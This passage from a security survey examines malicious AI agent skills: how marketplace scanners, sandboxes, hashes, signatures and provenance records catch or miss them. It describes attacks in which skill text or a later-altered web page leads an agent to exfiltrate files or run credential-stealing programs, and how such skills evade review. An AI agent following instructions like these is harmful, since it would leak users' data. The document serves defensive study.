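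The studies with the widest coverage found a few confirmed malicious skills per thousand in the large indexes. At a rate of 0.16%, someone who picked 30 skills at random would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. On ClawHub in early February, the chance would have been about 98%. People don't choose skills at random, and sticking to well-known ones should lower the risk, but TrojanPony's author was counting on people to look for those.

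## Reviewing and scanning skills before they are listed

Listing review is the automated or human examination of a skill before a marketplace offers it. Unlike a command-policy pipeline, a reviewer has access to the whole package, including the text an agent would later obey. Rejecting a skill at this stage also protects everyone who would have installed it.

A review method's detection rate is the share of malicious skills it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless skills it flags. Both rates depend heavily on the skills tested, so a score means little without the name of its test set.

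### Pattern matching and other static checks

Searching a skill's files for text that often appears in attacks is the method that takes the fewest resources, and Liu and colleagues began with it.

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a static scanner with five checks. The first is pattern matching. The second looks for text with the statistical profile of encrypted or encoded data. The third traces whether a script reads something secret, disguises it and sends it out. The other two look for unusual combinations of code packages and for scripts that do things SKILL.md doesn't declare. The scanner combines the results into a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 25 or more counts as an alarm.

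The researchers tested it on 2,000 public skills they assumed were harmless and 266 malicious ones they made, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills.

| Attack type in SkillsMetric's 266 samples | Samples | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain attack | 2 | 100% |
| Sending data to an outsider | 28 | 92.9% |
| Payload hidden inside other content | 28 | 92.9% |
| Code disguised with RSA encryption | 28 | 89.3% |
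| Dangerous command in plain view | 29 | 82.8% |
| Text disguised with XOR encoding | 19 | 68.4% |
| Cryptomining and other abuse of resources | 6 | 66.7% |
| Social engineering | 3 | 66.7% |
| Lasting backdoor | 11 | 63.6% |
| Encoded payload | 29 | 44.8% |
| Running a binary program | 19 | 42.1% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 41.7% |
| Attack split between modules | 3 | 33.3% |
| Running a remote script | 29 | 27.6% |
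| Changes to the system's environment | 9 | 22.2% |
| Destroying the user's files | 11 | 0% |

The scanner missed every file-destroying attack because they used the same commands as ordinary cleanup scripts. A rule against deleting files would have caught them, but it would also have flagged many harmless skills. The 41.7% detection rate for prompt injection overstates how well the scanner detects malicious instructions written in prose. The five samples it caught contained code blocks that triggered the pattern check, while samples containing only prose got through.

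The low rate for remote scripts may matter most in practice, because three quarters of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed used such scripts. However, the two studies may define the technique differently.

Overall, the scanner caught 62.4% of the malicious samples and wrongly flagged about 96 of the 2,000 harmless skills, or just under 5%. It processes 142 skills a second, so Chen and colleagues could score the SKILL.md files of 138,133 public skills in about 16 minutes. The scanner flagged 2,414 of them (1.75%). When the researchers inspected the highest scorers, most were legitimate security tools, such as skills for testing a network's defences.

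### A language model as the reader

A language model can read SKILL.md and the scripts together and judge what the instructions would have an agent do, however the author words them. Chen and colleagues put this kind of review at about one skill a second, over a hundred times slower than their static checks.

Guo and colleagues ran nine scanners made for skills, some in two modes, on all of MalSkillBench. This test set has 3,944 malicious skills, most of them generated, and 4,000 harmless ones from among the most downloaded skills on ClawHub. The table gives seven of the 12 results.

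| Scanner, tested on MalSkillBench | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, static mode | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
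| Sentry Skill Scanner, static mode | Rules | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Adding a model to the scanners greatly improved detection of malicious skills, but it also raised false alarms, because many useful skills also install helper programs, run commands and ask for access tokens. These scanners used small models, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might better distinguish malicious skills from useful ones.

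Most of the scanners were worse at catching attacks written as text than attacks in bundled code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the code attacks and 74.8% of the text attacks, and the Cisco scanner with a model caught 96.5% and 83.1%. Both caught only about a third of the skills that put biased or false content into the agent's answers. Sentry's full mode caught 97.6% of text attacks. The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection. Sentry's weakness was that it flagged nearly a quarter of ClawHub's most popular skills.

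VirusTotal's detection rate depended heavily on the test set. It caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills in MalSkillBench, but 87.9% of the 703 that came from real marketplaces. Most of those 703 delivered conventional malware, which antivirus engines are good at recognising. VirusTotal caught only 9.1% of the 33 real skills that stole credentials by other means. The test may also partly explain its very low false-alarm rate, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which had included VirusTotal since February.

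Security tools made for other purposes did badly on the same test set. Llama Guard 3, a model for detecting unsafe content, caught 12.9% of the malicious skills. Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector, caught all of them but also flagged every harmless skill.

Some organisations can't send private skills to an outside model, and Ou and colleagues designed their auditor, SkillLite, for models small enough to run locally. Small models tend to lose track of evidence scattered across a long package, so SkillLite splits up the work:

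1. Fixed rules collect every sensitive operation in the package, along with the lines around it.
2. The model reads SKILL.md and lists what the skill is for and which abilities that purpose would need.
3. The software puts the operations and the expected abilities into one report.
4. The model decides from this report whether anything in the skill goes beyond its purpose in a harmful way.

SkillLite's F1 score was 0.905 on MalSkillBench, 0.966 on SkillTrustBench, and 0.807 on the dataset that Liu and colleagues built from real marketplaces. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The best scanner in Guo and colleagues' own tests scored 0.886. SkillLite's lower score on the real skills suggests that the generated ones are easier to recognise. SkillLite took between 19 and 29 seconds per skill, and in all 15 combinations of model and test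 set it did better than asking the same small model directly for a verdict.

### Following the data from text into code

Some attacks look harmless when each file is reviewed separately. *From Instructions to Exploits* describes a skill for editing presentations whose instructions include running a backup script on the finished file. Together, the instruction and the script send the user's presentation to an attacker's server. The instruction looks harmless because a backup is a sensible last step, and the script looks harmless because many legitimate scripts upload files.

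The paper's scanner, SCS, turns a skill's written instructions into something close to code. A language model translates each instruction into operations from a fixed list, such as reading a file, running a script or sending data to a website, or marks it as containing none. SCS then combines these operations with those in the bundled scripts in a single graph that shows which steps supply data to which others. It labels each piece of data with how trustworthy its source is, how sensitive it is, and which operations produced it. The labels follow the data through the graph, and fixed rules flag dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data reaching a network request.

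In tests with five different models on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, SCS caught an average of 95.2% of the malicious skills and flagged about 24% of the harmless ones. AI-Infra-Guard came closest in accuracy. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, SCS classified 208 of the 234 skills correctly and AI-Infra-Guard 207. With GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker open model, SCS classified 84.6% correctly and AI-Infra-Guard 69.7%. SCS also used about 59,000 tokens per skill, compared with 243,000 for AI-Infra-Guard. The graph therefore seems to let review use fewer tokens and depend less on the model, without adding much to what a strong model can already do by reading.

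SCS translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of 400 steps from real skills entirely correctly, depending on the model, so a long skill may well contain a mistranslated step. A bigger limit for instruction-only attacks is that SCS's fixed list of operations has no entry for recommending a product. SCS would register money-radar's download of its product list, but probably not the instruction to always use the publisher's links. SCS's list does have an entry for attempts to override the agent's rules, and a language model makes the final judgment on those.

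### Running the skill in a sandbox

A reviewer can also have an agent run the skill on an isolated machine that contains fake passwords as bait, as Liu and colleagues did. This method works best when the skill includes its own code. Guo and colleagues ran their generated code attacks and found that a typical one left seven traces matching the expected harm, such as a connection to a particular address, while an attack that only changed the agent's answer left none. Short runs also miss delayed attacks.

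Guo and colleagues limit each run to six minutes. At that limit, a single machine would need more than a year to run 98,380 skills, but only 50 hours to run 500 new submissions, which is about how many the major platforms now receive in a day. A marketplace with a few machines could therefore run every new skill at least once.

A careful agent can make a malicious skill look safe. In the sandbox that Chen and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the bait passwords in only 1 of 150 runs with malicious skills, though not every attack was after them. A reviewer who checked only for stolen passwords would have passed nearly all of them. But in 69.3% of the runs, by a crude keyword count, the agent's output mentioned something like a malicious payload or a credential risk. The reviewer should therefore check what the agent wrote as well as what it did, and treat a refusal as evidence against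 the skill.

### Human reviewers

A human reviewer can use all of this evidence and also look outside the package, for instance by checking whether the company named in a listing knows the publisher. But human review is slow. At 15 minutes per skill, one person would need about 14 working years to review 98,380 skills.

Human reviewers also disagree with one another, and Liu and colleagues' reviewers sometimes did so even about skills that no scanner had flagged. Guo and colleagues had two experienced researchers check 300 of their generated skills, and the two agreed on every one, but they had an easier job because they had logs of each attack and knew that each skill was supposed to be malicious.

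### The same sentence in two skills

No list of forbidden phrases can separate a harmless instruction from a destructive one when both use the same words. For example, a skill that converts videos might make a working folder for temporary files and end with an instruction to delete the working folder. In a skill for reviewing code, where the working folder is the user's project, the same instruction would delete the project.

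A reviewer therefore has to work out what the skill is for, what that purpose requires, and whether each instruction fits. SkillLite's second and fourth steps do this explicitly. SkillsMetric's fifth check is meant to do something similar, but Chen and colleagues gave it the lowest weight because honest publishers are so inconsistent about declaring what their skills do. Guo and colleagues note that instructions about the agent's role or how it should answer don't reliably indicate a malicious skill either, because harmless skills contain many of them.

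The publisher writes both the skill and the description it is compared against, which weakens the comparison. A description such as "manage your inbox" makes reading, forwarding and deleting email look reasonable, and a vaguer one can make nearly anything look reasonable. Reviewers can partly correct for this by treating a broad purpose as a risk in itself.

In other cases, reviewers can't tell from the package alone whether a skill is safe. With the backup line in Skill-Inject, for example, a marketplace reviewer can establish that the skill sends files to a certain address, but only the person installing it knows whether the files should go there. The most useful result in such a case is probably a plain statement of where the data goes, rather than a verdict.

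### Why most alarms are false

Malicious skills are rare in the large indexes, so most of even a good scanner's alarms will be false. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills, of which 157 were malicious. A scanner that catches 95% of malicious skills and flags 5% of harmless ones would catch 149 of the 157, but it would also flag 4,911 of the 98,223 harmless skills. Only 2.9% of its 5,060 alarms would be correct, and a marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would reject 33 harmless ones for each malicious one.

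A second review stage changes this a good deal, because it checks only the skills the first stage flagged. If it is as accurate as the first, the result depends on whether the two stages make the same mistakes.

| Review | Alarms left | Malicious skills among them | Correct alarms | Malicious skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 5,060 | 149 | 2.9% | 8 |
| Two stages with unrelated mistakes | About 390 | 142 | 37% | 15 |
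| Two stages, where half of the first stage's false alarms recur | About 2,600 | 142 | 5.5% | 15 |

A person spending 15 minutes on each alarm would need about 1,265 hours to check those from one stage, but under 100 hours in the best two-stage case. That case misses seven more skills, and its second stage cannot recover the eight that the first let through. The last row shows the risk of pairing similar scanners, since a tool for testing network defences is likely to trigger alarms from both.

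Real scanners with a high detection rate also tend to have a false-alarm rate well above 5%. At the false-alarm rate Sentry's full mode showed on MalSkillBench, it would flag around 23,000 harmless skills in this collection. That estimate is probably too high, because the most downloaded skills tend to do more than the average skill and so look riskier.

The share of alarms that are correct depends just as much on how common malicious skills are in the marketplace. Koi counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub in early February. At that rate, 72% of the same assumed scanner's alarms would have been correct.

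Acting only when two scanners agreed would have discarded most of the useful alarms on ClawHub. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from May 2026: VirusTotal, a set of static rules, and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had an alarm from just one scanner.

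The scanners disagreed because they look for different things. ClawHub's own review labelled 206 of the skills malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. But SkillSpector had flagged three quarters of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub labelled suspicious. These figures don't measure accuracy, because the labels came from a language model that had access to the scanners' results. Still, a second stage that examines the evidence behind an alarm should do better than one that only adds another verdict.

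*From Instructions to Exploits* reports an SCS scan of 66,157 ClawHub skills from 20 April 2026, which flagged 2,473, or under 4%. The researchers ran each flagged skill in a sandbox, read the evidence, and confirmed 627 as malicious, about a quarter of those flagged. In the smaller test, which included many of the most installed skills, SCS had flagged 24% of the harmless ones. A benchmark's false-alarm rate may therefore be a poor guide to the review workload in a marketplace.

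### How ClawHub reviews skills

ClawHub has rebuilt its review process more than once during 2026. In February OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would examine every skill and summarise what its code did. ClawHub automatically approved skills rated benign, added a warning to the listings of those rated suspicious, and blocked downloads of those rated malicious. VirusTotal would also rescan all active skills daily, because a skill can change after its first review. This screening still missed the five malicious skills that Unit 42 found between February and May.

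In June, according to IT Brief UK, ClawHub added SkillSpector and Skill Cards that list each skill's function, publisher and origin. OpenClaw's reason was that malware scanning can't detect a mismatch between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour, as when a log summariser sends the logs elsewhere. By September, ClawHub had also added AI-Infra-Guard, which it calls A.I.G.

ClawScan, OpenClaw's own system, runs several scanners and passes their findings to a language model, which gives the verdict. GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts in Koc and colleagues' data. *ClawScan* (2026) is also free software, so a company can run it on skills from elsewhere.

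The judge's main question, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, is whether a skill's name, summary, requested authority and content "line up with what users would reasonably expect". This is the comparison of purpose and behaviour that instruction-only attacks call for. Each listing then gets one of six labels:

| Label | What it means for someone about to install |
|---|---|
| Pass | The audit found no visible issue above low risk |
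| Review | Read the findings first, as the skill may still be legitimate |
| Warn | The audit found a high-impact concern or a warning sign |
| Malicious | Do not install |
| Pending | The audits have not finished |
| Error | The audit could not finish |

A separate risk level (low, medium or high) describes how much power the skill has when used as intended. A skill that posts to a user's account might get a Review label and a medium risk level even if nothing about it seems dishonest. OpenClaw warns that a Pass is no guarantee.

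Neither SkillSpector nor A.I.G can block a skill by itself, which is wise given their false alarms. *From Instructions to Exploits* reports that in its test, SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 flagged 116 of the 117 malicious skills but also 71 of the 117 harmless ones. Even with the judge making the final decision, ClawHub labelled 38% of the skills in Koc and colleagues' data suspicious. Users who see warnings on more than a third of listings will probably stop reading the warnings.

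It is unclear whether ClawHub still uses VirusTotal. The September version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed it as a source of malware information for the audit, but by 25 November the page no longer listed it and included no explanation. If ClawHub has stopped using it, the marketplace has dropped the scanner that flagged most of its malicious skills in May, and the remaining scanners would have to cover known malware as well.

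Human review mostly happens later in the process. OpenClaw says it uses staff review, along with automated checks and user reports, to identify unsafe content. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, a publisher's listings can be hidden after a serious finding until someone has investigated it. ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and may act against an account automatically if the signs persist after a warning.

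A publisher whose skill gets the Malicious label can download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. Honest publishers need this option because scanners are often wrong, but the results also help publishers who write skills to escape review.

Some evidence suggests that ClawHub later removes malicious skills it misses at first. Of the 627 malicious skills SCS helped find in the April snapshot, only 23 were still identifiable through ClawHub's public records on 15 July, and all 23 were labeled malicious or suspicious. The records don't show how many people had installed the others before they disappeared.

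### Testing whether a skill helps

All of these methods look for harm. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) propose an admission test that instead checks whether a skill makes an agent better at its job. In an earlier benchmark they cite, 92 of 98 skills had no significant effect.

In one test, an agent attempts a series of similar tasks, each with and without the skill, and a program marks the results. The tasks don't exist until the publisher has registered the finished skill, so the skill can't contain the answers.

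The decision works like a bet that the skill helps, starting with a stake of 1. After each pair of attempts, the examiner multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(X − ½), where λ is the size of the bet. X is 1 if only the attempt with the skill passed, 0 if only the attempt without it passed, and ½ if both passed or both failed. With λ fixed at ½, a win multiplies the stake by 1.25, a loss multiplies it by 0.75, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The marketplace admits the skill if the stake reaches 20, which takes 14 wins in a row or a longer run of mixed results.

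If the skill doesn't help, the stake does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the examiner checks after every pair and stops as soon as the result looks good. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee when used this way. In simulations, a test meant to admit 5% of useless skills admitted between 20% and 34.5% of them.

Publishers can also keep resubmitting a skill until it passes. A useless skill submitted 20 times got through 42.4% of the time when every attempt faced the same threshold. Chettupalli and Dingari raise the threshold with each new attempt to keep the combined risk of all attempts within the original limit, which cut the figure to 2.4%.

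They tried the test with two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, for under $10 per study. It admitted three published skills, for academic references, news style and commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to saved changes). It refused skills with wrong instructions and one that contained the answers to old example tasks. It also admitted a placebo, a page of general advice on news writing that was supposed to make no difference but raised the pass rate. The test can establish that a text helps, but it doesn't explain why.

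The main practical obstacle is the number of tasks needed. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that a typical helpful skill needs 56 pairs of attempts, or 135 if the marketplace also wants to limit mistakes across its whole library, but the public benchmark behind that estimate has 18 pairs per skill. A marketplace would also need a way to generate and grade new tasks for every kind of skill it lists, which is much easier for citation formats than for financial advice.

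The test would have stopped yahoofinance, which couldn't have improved anyone's results, but it could well have let through TrojanPony's working copies of popular skills. Chettupalli and Dingari write that a certificate of helpfulness "is no evidence of safety". They ran a security scan on 87 benchmark skills and found no meaningful relation between the risk scores and how much the skills helped. They recommend that a marketplace publish the two results separately.

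## Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A review result applies only to the files that the reviewer examined. The publisher can edit them afterward, an attacker can upload a new version from the publisher's account, and a user can install a look-alike by mistake. Hashes, signatures and provenance records help people detect these problems. They work as well on prose as on code, which is an advantage for skills, but none of them shows that an instruction is harmless.

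### Hashes and manifests

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, gives 64 characters for a file of any length, and even the smallest edit produces a completely different string. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25. Nobody has found a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing one, so a matching hash is very strong evidence that two files contain the same bytes.

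An imaginary skill called meeting-notes has three files: SKILL.md, a template for the notes and a script that exports them as a PDF. Its publisher records a hash for each file in a list called a manifest. At installation, the installer downloads the files to a temporary folder, computes their hashes and compares them with the manifest. It also rejects the skill if any files are missing or extra, since an extra file could contain instructions. Everything matches, so the installer copies the skill into the directory where the agent looks for skills.

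SKILL.md ends with an instruction to email the finished notes to everyone who attended the meeting. Later, someone edits that sentence so that a copy also goes to an outside archive. The next installation gives these results (the hashes are made up and shortened):

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 4c1e…a907 | d85b…3f12 | Mismatch |
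| template.md | 91f0…6bd4 | 91f0…6bd4 | Match |
| export.py | 2ab7…e15c | 2ab7…e15c | Match |

The installer rejects the whole skill. It would also have rejected the skill if the edit had only corrected a spelling mistake, because comparing hashes shows that a file has changed but not whether the change matters.

The check also fails if an attacker can replace both SKILL.md and the manifest, because they can compute a new hash for the altered file and the installer will then find three matches. Users therefore need either their own record of the correct hash or a signature that the attacker can't produce.

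### Pins

A pin records the exact version of a skill or plugin that may be installed. For meeting-notes, the pin could be the hash of the manifest, which covers all three files because a change to any of them requires a change to the manifest. A version number is a weaker pin because a publisher may be able to put different files under the same number.

Plugin catalogues for coding agents can pin a Git commit instead. Git is the program most developers use to track versions, and a commit is a saved snapshot of a whole project, usually identified by a 40-character hash. Those hashes use an older method, SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Git now detects that technique, and an attacker would have to prepare both versions in advance, so this is a minor weakness compared with the failures below.

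A pin protects only the files it covers, so if a user pinned SKILL.md alone, a new instruction in template.md would go unnoticed. Claude Code and OpenClaw pick up edits to ordinary skill files during a session, so a check that runs only at installation would miss those edits. The agent's software could recompute the hashes whenever it loads a skill. This takes a fraction of a second, but people who adjust their own skills would have to update the pin after every edit.

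### Signatures

A digital signature shows who approved a manifest. The signer keeps a private key secret and makes a matching public key available to anyone. The signer's software uses the private key to compute a signature from the manifest, and other people use the public key to check the signature against the manifest. If anyone changes the manifest afterward, the check fails.

A marketplace can sign everything it distributes. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how such a signature shows that the files match what somebody uploaded, which protects users from a tampered copy of the registry on another server. The marketplace would also sign a release that a thief uploaded with a stolen access token, just as it would a genuine one.

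Linux distributions' signatures provide more assurance because the distributions control more of the process. Debian and Fedora build programs on their own machines from source code that vetted contributors upload, then sign the result. A skill marketplace that accepts uploads from anyone and signs them all can't offer the same assurance, even if it uses the same cryptography.

An author's signature shows that whoever signed the skill had the author's private key. Someone who has stolen only the author's marketplace password can't produce the signature. But users need a reliable way to learn which key belongs to the author, and the author has to keep the private key safe for years. Package registries have had limited success with this approach. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, stopped accepting a long-established type of author signature in May 2023, and the guide for RubyGems,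 its counterpart for Ruby, describes its own author-signing scheme as rarely used.

### Provenance attestations, Sigstore and SLSA

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where a package came from and how it was built or published. For meeting-notes, it might list the source repository, the commit and the workflow (the automated steps that turned the source into a release). An installer could then refuse any copy that didn't come from that workflow.

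Many of these statements use Sigstore, a free service that lets developers sign software without keeping a long-term key. For a package published through GitHub Actions, which runs workflows on GitHub's servers, signing works as follows:

1. GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived token that identifies its repository and workflow file.
2. The workflow creates a temporary pair of keys and sends Sigstore the public key and the token.
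3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to that workflow.
4. The workflow signs the package or attestation and discards the private key.
5. A public log records the signature, the certificate and the time.

Anyone can later check that the signature came from that workflow while the certificate was valid. The installer also has to know which workflow to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious skill from their own workflow with an equally valid certificate.

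The log combines the hashes of all its entries into a single hash. If its operator altered an old entry, the combined hash would no longer be consistent with the ones outsiders had saved, so the change would be hard to hide. The log doesn't check whether the statements it records are accurate. It can also help authors find signatures that someone else has made in their project's name, but only if they search for them.

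SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for describing how well a build process resists tampering. At its first build level, the package has a provenance record. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs that record. At the third, the service also keeps the signing keys away from the build steps, so a compromised build can't forge its own record. According to a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA that Nesbitt cites, the main obstacles to adopting the framework are complex implementation and unclear communication.

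Skills are much easier to check against their source than compiled programs, because most of their text needs no build step. The SKILL.md that users download should be identical to the one in the source repository, so anyone can compare the two.

Trusted publishing makes attestations easier to produce. Ordinarily, a workflow uploads a release with an access token that may stay valid for months, and anyone who steals the token can also upload releases. With trusted publishing, the author tells the registry which workflow may publish the package, and the workflow proves its identity with a short-lived credential. PyPI and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, both support trusted publishing. Since July 2025, npm has generated provenance by default for packages published this way.

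The registry still has to recognise the right workflow. According to Nesbitt, the SlugFest report found that npm's settings identified a repository by its name instead of its permanent ID, which is a problem if someone else takes over the name. Settings that npm hasn't validated now expire after 48 hours.

A compromised workflow can also publish malware with valid attestations. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. They published their first malicious releases through the project's own workflow, so those releases had valid attestations. A later batch, uploaded with a stolen token, had none. The difference helped investigators work out how each release was published, but anyone who checked the first batch's attestations before installing it would have been reassured.

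Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who published a malicious package to PyPI from their own public repository, without compromising anyone else's workflow. The repository contained the source of a harmless-looking tool, but its workflow fetched the malicious package, which the attacker had uploaded by hand, and sent it to PyPI through trusted publishing. An attestation for this release could correctly identify the repository and workflow. A reader would have had to open the workflow file to discover that the published files didn't come from the visible source.

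### Who changed the sentence?

Whether these checks would catch the altered sentence in meeting-notes depends on who altered it. The table applies to an agent that performs every check and refuses any skill without an attestation from the expected workflow.

| Source of the harmful sentence | Existing pin | Marketplace signature | Author's signature | Provenance attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
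| Someone who tampers with a download server | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| A thief with the author's upload token | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Someone who controls the author's workflow | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it, unless the workflow has the key | Misses it |
| The author, in an update | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
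| The author, in the first version | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The pin works best, but only until the user accepts an update. Someone then has to read the new text, or the user is trusting the author again. The last row describes yahoofinance and money-radar, whose publishers presumably wrote the harmful instructions themselves. Signatures might have linked those skills to a particular account or key, which would help a marketplace ban a repeat offender, but they wouldn't have made the instructions safer to follow.

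### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) could install plugin files that didn't match the pinned commit. Each agent correctly read the pinned commit in the marketplace's catalogue, downloaded the plugin's repository and requested that commit from Git, but then installed whatever files Git had put in the working folder.

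The agents didn't check which commit those files belonged to. AIR found that someone who controlled the repository could make Git supply different files, which the agent would install while still reporting the pinned commit. The reviewed commit was unchanged and the catalogue was correct, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with either. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) points out that GitHub's documentation had described pinned plugins as immune to later changes in a repository's branches.

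*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a fix that takes one line of code. After Git checks out the files, the agent compares their commit with the pinned one and stops if they differ. A marketplace can't do this check because the mismatch arises on the user's machine. AIR says a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and it wouldn't protect Gemini CLI.

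| Agent | First fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR the next day |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no fix as of 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users and won't patch it |

It is unclear whether GitHub has fixed Copilot since then. Digital Matters found no mention of the flaw in Claude Code's release notes, so users may not have realized how important the update was. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier companies use to look up known vulnerabilities, so an automated inventory might not have flagged old versions either.

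AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the agent can install the swapped files without any action by the user. The attacker must still control the repository of a plugin that the user has installed. Digital Matters lists three ways to get that control: the author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. AIR had earlier reported 925 skills hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents, which suggests that the third is a practical concern.

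Researchers had already reported supply-chain vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by April, so AIR's further claim that Plugin4Shell is the first in the AI agent ecosystem is hard to accept. Plugin4Shell is distinctive because four companies made the same mistake in a control that careful organisations relied on.

### A page that changed after the review

A working pin can still leave the agent open to new instructions. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with brand-landingpage, a skill that interviewed users about their brand and designed a web page for them. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the experiment from the public skill file. The skill used Stitch, Google's design tool, and directed the agent to an online documentation page for help installing it. The page's address contained the product's name, but AIR owned it.

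*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill passed every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's. AIR then changed the page that the skill told agents to read. An agent following the skill's instructions would now treat AIR's new text as the correct installation procedure. The skill itself stayed the same, so its hash still matched, and any signature or attestation would have remained valid.

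AIR, which sells protection against such attacks, advertised the skill on Instagram and says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The experiment's payload was deliberately harmless and collected only the user's email address. AIR later wrote in its account of Plugin4Shell that it had "seized control" of these agents, but that describes only what it could have done by putting other instructions on the page.

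Only the address was wrong. Hoppe argues that every other instruction in the file would be sensible in an honest skill for a new and fast-changing tool, and he thinks anyone who didn't already know Google's address could not have noticed the problem. That seems right for most users, and certainly for an agent told to proceed with the installation. A marketplace reviewer could do better by starting from Google's own website and checking whether it led to the same documentation.

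### Clean copies that turned malicious

In the campaign that Zenity investigated, the attacker changed the skills themselves after they had gained users. On 2 July 2026, the attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills, into a repository with a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July. Their text was still identical to the originals, so a review that day would have found nothing wrong.

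On 6 July, the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository. The skills' documents stayed clean until 11 July, when the attacker put the same malicious installation guide in seven places. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and the agent opened the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The guide led it to run a program that stole passwords and access keys. On 11 July, the leading skill ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list.

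The figure of 1.7 million downloads comes from this family. The installs its skills gained while they were clean helped them look trustworthy once they turned malicious.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the files can change between the check and their use. Pinning the skill to its 5 July version would have kept the malicious guide off a user's machine. The pin would have had to cover every file in the skill, and other skills too, because the attacker had some of them send the agent to the skill containing the guide.

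A marketplace could also tie each listing to the version it reviewed and review every change before offering it. Honest publishers would then have to wait for approval even to correct a sentence, and reviewers would have far more work. A marketplace that only indexes repositories would have to pin its install command to the approved commit, or users would still get whatever the repository contained when they ran the command.

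### Official-looking names

Users also need to know that the publisher is who they think it is. Plugin names on ClawHub can begin with a scope, such as @openclaw/, which is meant to identify the organisation that published the plugin. In June 2026, the security company Manifold found that unrelated accounts owned 23 plugins under the official @openclaw and @clawhub scopes, which is known as scope squatting. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that ClawHub hadn't reserved those scopes for their owners across all existing packages.

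An official-looking name is risky even if the plugin contains no malicious code. According to HEAL Security, several of the 23 plugins had powerful capabilities, such as making payments without supervision or running Git commands on the user's machine. A user who believed that OpenClaw had written them would have had less reason to look closely. Underhill (2026) reports in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* that 557 of ClawHub's 1,508 plugins had a scope, so the problem could have been larger.

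Signing each plugin wouldn't have solved this. ClawHub's signature would have confirmed that the unrelated account uploaded those files, but a user who looked only at the name would still have been wrong about who published them. The marketplace has to verify who owns a name before a signature can help.

Manifold reported the 23 plugins on 17 June, and ClawHub had unlisted them all by 19 June. Under a new dispute process, OpenClaw also lets people ask staff to review a scope, a publisher's name or a package that appears to impersonate a project. Staff can reserve the name, transfer it or hide the listing. This helps owners who discover a problem, but not users who install the plugin before anyone complains. TechRadar reports that Zenity found hundreds of empty package names that someone was apparently holding for later attacks.

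### Who signs skills in December 2026

Skills are well behind conventional packages in signing and provenance. The Agent Skills specification requires only a SKILL.md file, so a skill with no manifest, signature or attestation is valid. It is unclear whether ClawHub, skills.sh or any of the main agent vendors signs individual skills or publishes attestations for them.

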